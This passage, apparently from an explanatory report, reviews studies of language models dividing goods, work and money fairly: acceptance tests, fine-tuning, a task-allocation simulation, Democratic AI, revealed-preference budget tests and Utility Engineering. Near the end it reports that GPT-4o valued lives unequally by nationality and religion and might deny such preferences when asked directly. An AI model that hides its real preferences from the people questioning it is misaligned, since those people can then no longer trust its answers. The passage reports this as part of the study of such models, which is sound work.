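| DeepSeek-70B | 82 | 58 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 5 |
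| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 4 |

People and models ranked the standards in the same order, but GPT-5.6-Terra treated envy as almost disqualifying. DeepSeek-70B, a mid-sized reasoning model, came closest to the rate at which people accepted shares, but it often accepted different shares and matched individual answers only 63 per cent of the time.

Han and colleagues warn that when no envy-free division exists, a model that insists on one could reject a share that its user would have accepted, and so block a deal that would have left everyone better off.

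People's answers also don't provide one stable standard to copy. People accepted 73 per cent of shares when asked whether the share was acceptable, but only 31 per cent when the researchers offered a swap. GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance rates were much closer together, at 30 and 26 per cent. An institution that wanted its model to judge as people do would have to decide which question measured the judgment it cared about.

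The wording of the question also affected which standard the models appealed to. The researchers used another language model to classify the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When these models were shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When they were offered a swap in a division that wasn't envy-free, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain. These classifications are approximate, since a second model agreed with about 78 per cent of them. Han and colleagues recommend that designers treat the wording of the question as part of the system and require the model to report the standard it applied.

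### Why accepting a share differs from dividing for others

A pirate who accepts $58 has said only that they can live with that amount, not whether another pirate should get less. In most versions of the question, they also didn't know how much the others valued anything. An allocator has to compare everyone's claims and search the possible divisions for a good one. Someone who is easygoing about their own share might still be scrupulous as the executor of a will.

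In one version, the respondents learned how much the other pirates valued the shares and could swap. People made about 17 per cent of the available swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, while most models made none. Most models made more than 80 per cent of the swaps that harmed neither side, compared with 48 per cent for people. A delegate could reasonably behave as the models did, since its job is to serve its user, but self-interest is improper in an allocator. An allocator has no share of its own to protect, so these answers are little guide to how it would treat the recipients.

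The study is therefore more relevant to delegates than to allocators. It also leaves out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are often the main reasons for giving a scarce public service to one person rather than another. Han and colleagues propose testing impartial observers next.

### Training models on human answers

Han and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 1,190 of the human answers. They then tested both on 310 answers to scenarios that were not in the training data.

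Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 46 to 73 per cent after training, but some of that gain did not come from better judgement. On two versions of the question that asked whether a share was acceptable, the model had mostly answered "no" before training and answered "yes" every time afterwards. "Yes" was the most common human answer, so agreement on one of these versions rose from 27 to 80 per cent, even though the model no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones.

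Gemma's overall agreement fell from 56 to 50 per cent. On the two versions that offered a swap, it fell from 70 to 16 per cent on one and from 58 to 18 per cent on the other. Giving the most common human answer to each question would have matched 81 per cent of the test answers, more than either trained model did.

Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the small amount of data and don't rule out fine-tuning in general. A larger dataset might teach a model which features of a share people care about. The institution would still have a disagreement to settle, because a model that returns one verdict per case can't represent a public divided over that case.

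### Letting the model interpret and an algorithm divide

If a model follows a standard best when the prompt reads like a mathematical problem, an institution could give that problem to a program that solves it exactly. Cookson and colleagues suggest using the language model to prepare the problem and a conventional algorithm to calculate who gets what. The model would use context to identify, for instance, which goods belong together or where somebody has probably entered a wrong value. The algorithm would not make the kind of logical error that led GPT-4o to an unfair division in Hosseini and Khanna's experiment.

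Suppose a brother and sister have to divide a piano, a clock and a desk. They first agree on an objective, such as maximum Nash welfare. Each then writes a letter describing what the objects mean to them, and the model converts each letter into points that add up to 100. Each sibling sees their own points and answers a few questions from the model to check them, such as whether the brother would rather have the piano or the other two objects together. Once both approve their points, an algorithm computes the division. The siblings can keep the table of points and rerun the calculation, and except in exact ties, they'll get the same result whichever of them is listed first.

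Universities already use the algorithmic half of this arrangement to allocate places on courses. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) describes Course Match, a system in which students give each course a value between 0 and 100 and can enter an adjustment between −200 and 200 for any pair. A timetable's value is the sum of its course values and any adjustments that apply. If a student values two courses at 60 and 50 and adds 30 because they complement each other, the pair is worth 140. If two others are worth 70 and 65 but cover the same material, an adjustment of −60 reduces that pair to 75.

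Such a form is hard to fill in accurately, because 20 courses make 190 pairs and 15,504 possible timetables of five courses. Auctions in which people bid for combinations of items have the same problem, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of items.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) tested a language model as a proxy for students in course allocation. Students describe their preferences in ordinary sentences, such as a wish not to take two courses together because their topics overlap. The model interprets these descriptions and supplies the preferences to an existing allocation mechanism, which still assigns the places. The study reports that the approach worked with different language models and when the descriptions varied in detail and accuracy. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* applies a similar idea to participatory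 budgeting.

This arrangement suits course allocation because students are the best judges of which courses they want. It suits lead testing or emergency housing less well because the crucial number there is an estimate of need, which applicants' wishes can't provide.

Errors in the valuations remain even where the arrangement fits. In the siblings' case, suppose the brother writes fondly about learning to play the piano, and the model overestimates how much he wants it:

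| | Piano | Clock | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Brother's real values | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Model's reading of his letter | 60 | 25 | 15 |

With the real values, maximum Nash welfare gives the sister the piano and the brother the clock and desk, because this division has the largest product of their values, 50 × 55 = 2,750. With the model's reading of those values, the brother gets the piano and the sister gets the rest, for a product of 60 × 50 = 3,000. The algorithm worked correctly, and the division is envy-free according to the table it received. But the brother's share is really worth 45 to him, and he would prefer his sister's, which is worth 55 to him. A fairness guarantee therefore protects people only if the values in the table are right.

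Asking the brother to check his points would probably catch this error, but it may miss subtler ones, especially if he finds numbers harder to judge than words. The model also has to guess about anything he didn't mention, and its guess may reflect what it associates with brothers in general. People who write vividly could gain an advantage over those who write briefly. Fixing everyone's total at 100 points stops applicants from inflating all their values at once, but they can still overstate how much they want one popular object.

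Somebody also still has to choose the objective, since the algorithm can't choose between conflicting standards. Separating that choice from the calculation at least forces somebody to make it first, in a form that the people affected can read and challenge.

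## A simulation in which models share out work among twelve recipients

Many institutions allocate the same thing repeatedly, so each choice affects what would be fair next time. For example, a council fills flats as they fall vacant, and a manager hands out shifts every week. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of allocation with 20 language models as allocators. Most of the researchers worked at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The models date from March to September 2025, and newer ones have since replaced the best known of them. Shi and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version in the proceedings of ACL, a leading language technology conference, with the same number of models and mostly the same conclusions.

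### How the simulation works

The model plays the mayor of a small town who must assign the tasks in a large project to twelve members. Its instructions are to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no explanation of how to weigh fairness against efficiency. Members earn a commission for every task they receive, even if they fail at it, so the study measures each member's welfare by the number of tasks they receive.

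The twelve members are themselves language models, much smaller than most of the allocators, and the allocator knows them only by codes such as AAA. Their tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. Each round has four steps:

1. The allocator reads a task, writes out its reasoning and names a member.
2. The member attempts the task and succeeds only if its answer exactly matches the official one. The attempt has a cost, which is the length of the answer divided by the speed at which that member produces text.
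3. The allocator receives feedback: the result, a table of every member's tasks, successes and costs so far, the town's overall return and the Gini coefficient of the task counts.
4. If the member failed, the allocator can give the task to somebody else, up to a fixed number of attempts. Then the next task arrives.

The return is the total reward for completed tasks divided by the total cost. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same number of tasks, towards 1, when one member has them all. For *n* members with task counts *x*ᵢ, it is the sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2*n*² times the average count.

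Each model worked through 63 sequences of 50 tasks, and repeated attempts brought each sequence to about 100 rounds. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same members did well throughout a sequence. The mayor could therefore get the most from the budget by relying on a few members, or share the work widely and accept a lower return.

### A small example of the score

Shi and colleagues combine the two goals in one number, (1 − Gini) × return. Suppose a town has four members and 16 tasks, each attempted once. One member solves every task it is given, the other three solve half of theirs, and every attempt costs 1.

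| Tasks for each member | Solved | Return | 1 − Gini | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Equal sharing gets the highest score, although the town solves six fewer tasks than it could. But if every attempt by the three weaker members cost 10, equal sharing would score only 0.08, and giving everything to the best member would score highest, at 0.25.

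If an allocator divides the work equally among some members and gives the rest none, the equality figure (1 − Gini) is the fraction of members who get work, as the first row shows. A figure of 0.25 in the twelve-member town is therefore as unequal as dividing all the work equally among three members.

### Twenty models and four simple rules

For comparison, the researchers ran four rules that need no language model. The first gives each task to the member who has had the fewest so far and breaks ties in favour of the one with the highest return. The second picks from the few members with the highest return so far, the third picks at random, and the fourth picks from the six members with the highest return. The table shows these rules and a selection of the models.

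| Allocator | Score | 1 − Gini | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: best performers | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Kimi K2 (3rd) | 28.48 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 28.06 | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 27.98 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Rule: random choice | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
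| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 27.59 | 0.483 | 61.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 24.20 | 0.525 | 48.20 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 18.66 | 0.444 | 46.79 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (20th) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: top half | 17.01 | 0.534 | 34.25 |

The fewest-tasks rule and the best-performers rule beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. A model could have matched either rule by using the feedback table, which listed every member's task count and return.

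Only the top-half rule did worse than every model. Its return was barely higher than random choice's. This is strange for a rule that favours the more productive members, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The order of the leading models is less certain than the table suggests. The paper gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4 with the unaltered prompt, 27.98 and 30.22. That difference is about as large as the gap between first and fifth place.

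### Were the models utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. This fits the results, since all 20 models shared the work less equally than random choice did and got a higher return. It also fits Cookson and colleagues' finding that models told to be fair tend to favour collective welfare.

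But allocating work only for productivity should have produced a return close to the 122.19 achieved by the best-performers rule. The most efficient model, Hunyuan-TurboS, achieved 57 per cent of that. GPT-5's allocation was about as unequal as sharing the work among five of the twelve members, yet its return was only 5 points higher than that of the fewest-tasks rule. Grok 4 was less equal and less efficient than the fewest-tasks rule, so a trade-off between equality and efficiency can't justify its choices. These models' allocations may have been poor attempts to pick productive members.

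The word "utilitarian" is also imprecise, because the benchmark measures a preference for output over equality. The study measures a member's welfare by tasks received, but it measures efficiency by output per unit of cost. Members earn a commission even when they fail, and another member then earns one for the second attempt, so a wasteful mayor could hand out more commissions than an efficient one. A strict utilitarian who counted commissions as welfare might prefer the wasteful mayor.

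### Trusting the CV over the record

Returns may have been low partly because the prompt that the models received at the start listed each member's scores on five public tests of ability, but not their costs. Able members can be expensive. In a sample of feedback that the paper prints, the member with the second-highest average test score costs 5.636 per task, while another with a somewhat lower score costs 0.067.

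The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each model's allocation followed these initial scores and, separately, the members' actual returns. The correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| | With initial test scores | With actual returns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.61 | 0.75 |
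| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Grok 4 kept giving work to members with good test scores, largely regardless of their results. GPT-5 and DeepSeek followed actual returns about equally closely, but GPT-5 followed the initial scores much more closely than DeepSeek did. An institution that supplies a reputation score alongside a record of results should check which of the two its model is using. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and the researchers didn't rerun the simulation without the test scores, which would have shown how much damage the scores did.

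The models that people prefer to chat with tended to do worse as allocators, at least by the simulation's score. Shi and colleagues compared their ranking with the one on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first in the simulation but 25th on Arena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came 19th in the simulation and joint first on Arena. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.6.

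### Shorter reasoning, threats and rewards

The 2025 version also reports that models become more utilitarian when they have to think less. The researchers asked nine models to explain each choice either very briefly or in a single sentence. With the one-sentence limit, inequality rose in eight of the nine, but the return rose in only five, so the results only partly support the claim. For Hunyuan-TurboS, the equality figure fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and the return fell from 69 to 47.

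The one-sentence limit did not change the average length of answers from OpenAI's o3, but the model's return still fell from 52 to 41. Differences of that size may therefore have little to do with the length of the reasoning. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer lists this finding.

In another test, the researchers added a message to the mayor's instructions. One version said that the mayor must be fair or risk dismissal. Another said that the mayor must be fair and that greater fairness could strengthen the mayor's position. Two milder versions appealed to justice and to the team's shared values. The top five and bottom five models received all four versions.

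| Message | Average change in 1 − Gini | Average change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Reward | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Milder appeals | +0.02 to +0.03 | −1.0 to −2.7 |

Some models' results changed much more than the average. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's equality figure from 0.48 to 0.70 and cut its return from 72 to 53. But no message made any of the ten models share out work as equally as random choice did. The highest score, 34.73 for DeepSeek-V3-0324 with the promise of a reward, was still lower than the fewest-tasks rule's score.

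Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. Their experiment can't establish this, because the threat and the reward both came with the order "You must be fair", and the milder appeals did not. The models may have been following the order rather than responding to the consequences. Testing a message with only the order would have separated the two explanations.

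The 2026 abstract presents the effect as evidence that models are easy to manipulate. An allocator that becomes fairer when its operator demands fairness is arguably working as most institutions would want. The danger is that an operator can change who gets work by adding one sentence to the prompt, without the people who depend on that work knowing. An institution could reduce that danger by publishing the full prompt and recording every change to it. The simulation doesn't show whether applicants could sway the allocator, because its members had no way to plead for more tasks.

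### What the town leaves out

The allocator had full records of only the three most recent rounds. The running totals made up for much of this, but they didn't include the model's reasons for earlier choices or the kinds of task each member had failed. A system with a longer memory might do better.

The members also had nothing at stake. The researchers had run all twelve on every task beforehand and looked up the stored results, so a member who got no work for 50 rounds performed exactly as before. People left without work lose skills, complain or leave. Someone who gets little work may also need it more than the others, have been ill, or prefer the free time. The simulation records none of this, and its equality figure counts every difference in the number of tasks as equally unfair, whatever the reason.

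Despite these omissions, the simulation may be an acceptable first test for an office that distributes work among staff. The omissions matter much more for housing or medical care, because an allocator could score perfectly in this town and still be unable to recognise need.

### Who chose the score?

The researchers chose to score the models on the product of fairness and efficiency. The prompt mentioned both and promised feedback on them, but it didn't mention the score and contained no instruction for the mayor to maximise the product. A model that put more weight on output broke no instruction, so a low score can reflect disagreement with the researchers' weighting as well as any lack of skill.

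Shi and colleagues multiplied the two figures so that no allocator could score well by ignoring one of them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example of this approach, a system called the AI Economist that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality.

Because the score multiplies equality by return, doubling equality still makes up for halving the return. Other weightings would change the ranking. If the score used the square root of the equality figure, which gives equality less weight, the averages in the table would put the best-performers rule ahead of the fewest-tasks rule by about 61 to 38, and Claude Sonnet 4 would replace DeepSeek as the leading model. If it used the square, random choice would beat all 20 models.

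No calculation can show which of these weightings is right, but *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) makes the choice explicit. Its objective combines efficiency and fairness using a weight between 0 and 1, which somebody has to set and can be asked to defend.

### Letting people vote on the rule

An alternative is to let the people affected decide. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to devise a way of sharing money that people would vote for. The system was a neural network that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), not a language model. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

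Volunteers played an investment game in groups of four for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same number, from 2 to 10. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a referee then divided it among the players.

Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three well-known principles would divide it as follows:

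| Principle | Richest player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of their coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

How the fund is divided affects what people contribute next, but the Tencent simulation leaves this effect out. When the fund was split equally, players could benefit without paying in, and contributions fell over time. Under the liberal egalitarian principle, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richest player did not.

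Koster and colleagues first trained networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained the referee to win as many votes as possible from these simulated players, tested it on new volunteers and used the results to improve the simulation. In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in further paid rounds. The AI's scheme won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian scheme and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. When the initial inequality was greatest, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian scheme.

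The winning scheme mostly rewarded people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. A scheme trained on simulated players who maximised their own income did worse. It paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Of the 736 people who tried both, 57.2 per cent preferred the scheme trained on human behaviour.

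Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's scheme to the referees' by 63.3 to 36.7 per cent. On average, the referees gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously.

These voters had experienced both schemes and had money at stake, which makes their votes better evidence than answers to a questionnaire about imaginary goods. But the researchers chose a majority vote as the objective, designed the game and selected most of the rival schemes. A majority can also vote to exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building minority protections into the objective. They also state that their results don't support "AI government" and that elected people should remain in charge of putting policies into effect.

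In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They regard the study as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and public debate. People may change their minds about what they want during a debate, but a system that adds up existing preferences treats them as fixed. The players in the game could learn from experience, but they chose between two schemes that they had no say in designing. A housing authority would be doing the same if it asked tenants to pick one of two points systems instead of letting them debate what should earn points.

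### Later work on choosing the objective

Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, review how neural networks have since helped to design auctions, taxes and redistribution schemes. They warn that more powerful networks are often harder to interpret, and that conclusions drawn from simulated people depend on the quality of the simulation. The 2022 referee was not hard to interpret, because it had no memory of earlier rounds and the researchers could chart its entire policy.

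*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* also studies repeated allocation, but without a language model. The planner specifies how to combine individual benefits into one measure of social welfare. A statistical method then learns from results how to distribute the resource over time to maximise that measure.

Before choosing such a measure, an institution might want to know which one people or models already favour. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose finding out through a series of comparisons. They use a family of measures called power means, which for individual benefits *u*₁ to *u*ₙ have the form

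*M*ₚ = ((*u*₁ᵖ + … + *u*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, so maximising it maximises total welfare. As *p* approaches 0, it ranks divisions by the product of people's benefits, as maximum Nash welfare does. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, which is the maximin standard.

A single comparison can rule out much of this range. Suppose one division gives two people 40 each, and another gives them 20 and 80. The second has the higher average, the first is better for the worst-off person, and the shares in each multiply to 1,600. Someone who follows a power mean must have a *p* below 0 if they prefer the first division and above 0 if they prefer the second. Further comparisons narrow the range, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In experiments with language models, Becquey and colleagues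 found that the method converged quickly and that the models differed in their social preferences.

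## Whether a model's spending choices and its trade-offs between lives are coherent

Inferring a model's social preferences from its answers, as Becquey and colleagues did, makes sense only if the answers are consistent with one another. The strongest early evidence that they can be came from budget experiments. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of small spending decisions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and its choices contradicted one another less than people's did. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but later studies use the same test.

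### How choices can contradict each other

Economists can't observe what people want, so they look at what people buy and what else they could have bought with the money. If a shopper picks one basket when another was affordable, they infer that the shopper prefers the first. This approach, called revealed preference, checks whether a single set of tastes could explain all the choices, without judging the tastes themselves.

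Suppose a shopper spends £10 on fruit on each of two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket chosen | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had £2 left over. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed tastes can explain both choices. They bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, and could have had the same two baskets for £16 instead of £20 by buying each on the other day. Buying 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, then 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, would have been consistent, because each basket would have cost £11 on the other day.

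The general rule also covers longer chains of choices. Suppose *p*ᵢ is the set of prices at choice *i* and *x*ᵢ is the basket chosen. The choice directly reveals a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ if *x*ⱼ was affordable, meaning *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ. Under the **generalised axiom of revealed preference**, if a chain of such preferences leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ, the chooser never picks *x*ⱼ when *x*ᵢ is strictly cheaper. Afriat proved in 1967 that choices obey this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function, in which more is always better, could have produced them.

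A long series of choices almost always contains some contradiction, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are, usually with Afriat's **efficiency index**. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines it as the largest proportion of each budget at which all violations of the axiom disappear. In the fruit example, the rejected basket cost £8 of the £10 budget each time. If we count only £8 as available, neither rejected basket would have left money to spare, and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, and choices without any contradiction score 1.

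### GPT's scores and people's

Chen and colleagues asked the model to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. They told it to act as a human decision-maker and pick the solutions it liked most, and they repeated the exercise 100 times for each of four kinds of decision. In the risk task, the goods were two assets with equal chances of paying out. In the time task, they were payments today and payments in a month. In the social task, they were money for the decision-maker and money for a randomly matched stranger, and in the food task, they were meat and tomatoes.

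The researchers also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and gave each person one of three versions of the tasks. The first two columns of the table show average efficiency scores in the standard version, and the last two show how the model did in the other two versions.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
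| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, between 81 and 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no contradictions, depending on the task. Luck can't explain this, since 99.9 per cent of simulated choosers who picked at random contradicted themselves. The model also bought less of a good when its relative price rose, more reliably than people did. But people scored highly too, and the gap between their scores and the model's was less than 4 per cent of the budget in every task.

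The reworded version kept the budgets identical and changed only how the prompt stated prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". For example, "1 point = 2 units" became "0.5 points = 1 unit". The model's scores fell in all four tasks, most in the social one, where 88 of 100 runs scored below 0.9. In that task, the model tended to give relatively more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. People's scores also fell in the risk and time tasks, but by less than the model's.

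Asking the model to choose from a list of 11 ways to divide the same budget, instead of letting it divide the money freely, had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model may have fallen back on phrases common in its training text, so that an unfamiliar price format led it towards an even split and a list of options led it towards the first or last item. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned its near-perfect scores with prices written one way, and its choices would have been much less coherent for an office that wrote them the other way.

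The model's scores barely changed when the researchers raised the temperature, although it then failed to give a valid answer in up to 9.8 per cent of cases. The scores also did not change when the prompt gave the decision-maker a particular age, sex, education or ethnicity. The researchers regard this as mildly reassuring about bias, but it is only weak evidence that the model would allocate resources without discrimination, because the test did not vary the characteristics of the recipients.

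### Later tests of the same kind

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four families of models.

| | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Averages from earlier studies of people | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

All four models scored far better than random choosers. GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than people in both tasks, while Llama and Qwen were within the human range in the risk task. So high consistency in simple budget tasks is not limited to one old model.

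*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers budget tasks, consumer choices, moral choices and belief updating. It concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that results depend on the prompt, the model and its version.

Developers might try to remove this fragility through training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving a model budget problems about groceries, retirement savings or the use of time, computing the efficiency index of its choices and penalising it by 1 minus the index. This would require no labelled answers, since the penalty depends only on whether the choices are consistent with each other. For the same reason, the penalty would not favour one set of consistent values over another.

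### Consistency with any values at all

A chooser can score 1 on this test without considering anyone's needs. A program's choices are fully consistent if it always spends half its points on each good, or if it always keeps everything or always gives everything away in the social task. The index can't distinguish a fair allocator from a selfish one, because economists designed it to take tastes as given.

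The index even misses some plain mistakes. In the risk task, someone who always puts every point on the first asset scores 1, even when, in some rounds, the second asset is just as likely to pay out and would pay twice as much. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes stricter versions of the index that also check whether choosers pass over such clearly better options.

To examine what the model's consistent choices favoured, Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the social task. A weight of 1 on one's own payment means pure selfishness, 0.5 means caring equally about both people, and 0 means pure altruism. The estimated weight was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model also put somewhat more emphasis than people did on the total paid out, as opposed to equality. Many people would admire these values in somebody dividing their own money, but the same values would be a drawback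 in a delegate, which is supposed to serve its user. Chen and colleagues estimated them separately from the efficiency score, and the model could have had the same score with much less attractive values.

### Putting a price on lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported coherent preferences that were much harder to defend. They tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt listed two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and required the answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

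They then looked for scores that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will choose the first 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

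The fit was better for more capable models. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If coin tosses decided every comparison, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

An exchange rate between lives requires one more step. The researchers included outcomes that differed only in the number of people saved and the country they came from. For each country they fitted the curve

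*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people, *b* is the utility of saving one person and *a* sets how fast utility grows with numbers. The exchange rate comes from finding the two numbers of people that give equal utility.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 1.00 for Japan and −0.15 for the United States. Saving one person in Japan then has a utility of 1.00. Saving *N* Americans has the same utility when 0.5 ln(*N*) − 0.15 = 1.00, so ln(*N*) = 2.3 and *N* is about 10. If *a* differs between countries, the answer depends on the starting number of people, and the researchers combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate.

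In the real data, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar test on religion, it traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

No institution could defend these rates, even if the choices contained no cycles. The shape of the curve would be troubling even if it were the same for every country. On a logarithmic curve, saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds as much utility as saving two instead of one. The paper also reports that larger models come closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. A model that did this with a logarithmic curve would be indifferent between saving 30 people for certain and a coin toss between saving one and saving 900,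 although the coin toss saves about 450 people on average. This indifference is coherent, but few emergency planners would accept it.

### When the model may answer that lives are equal

The prompt gave the models no option to rate two outcomes as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this mattered by asking GPT-4o to compare people's lives in every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, in both directions and three times over. One version used a four-point scale that forced the model to lean one way, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

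On the four-point scale, the model again preferred some countries to others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues argue that the apparent ranking came largely from how the question was asked. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their results can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one figure.

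They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task with five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated pairs of cover letters that had similar content but expressed contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring the models to give a reason before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

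The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o valued everyone equally, because developers train chatbots to avoid offensive statements and "No preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life matters more. The forced answers are no better evidence of the model's real preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues could respond that their method was built to get past this kind of denial. A model with no preference must still pick an option when forced to choose, and a small habitual leaning repeated over thousands of questions can look like a firm ranking.

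Which answer is sincere matters less to an allocator. An office with one flat and two equally needy families can't reply "No preference", so a real allocation is closer to the forced version. A model that always broke such ties against the same group would harm that group as much as one that valued it less. An institution can avoid this by letting the model declare a tie and then drawing lots, an option that *Utility Engineering* didn't offer.

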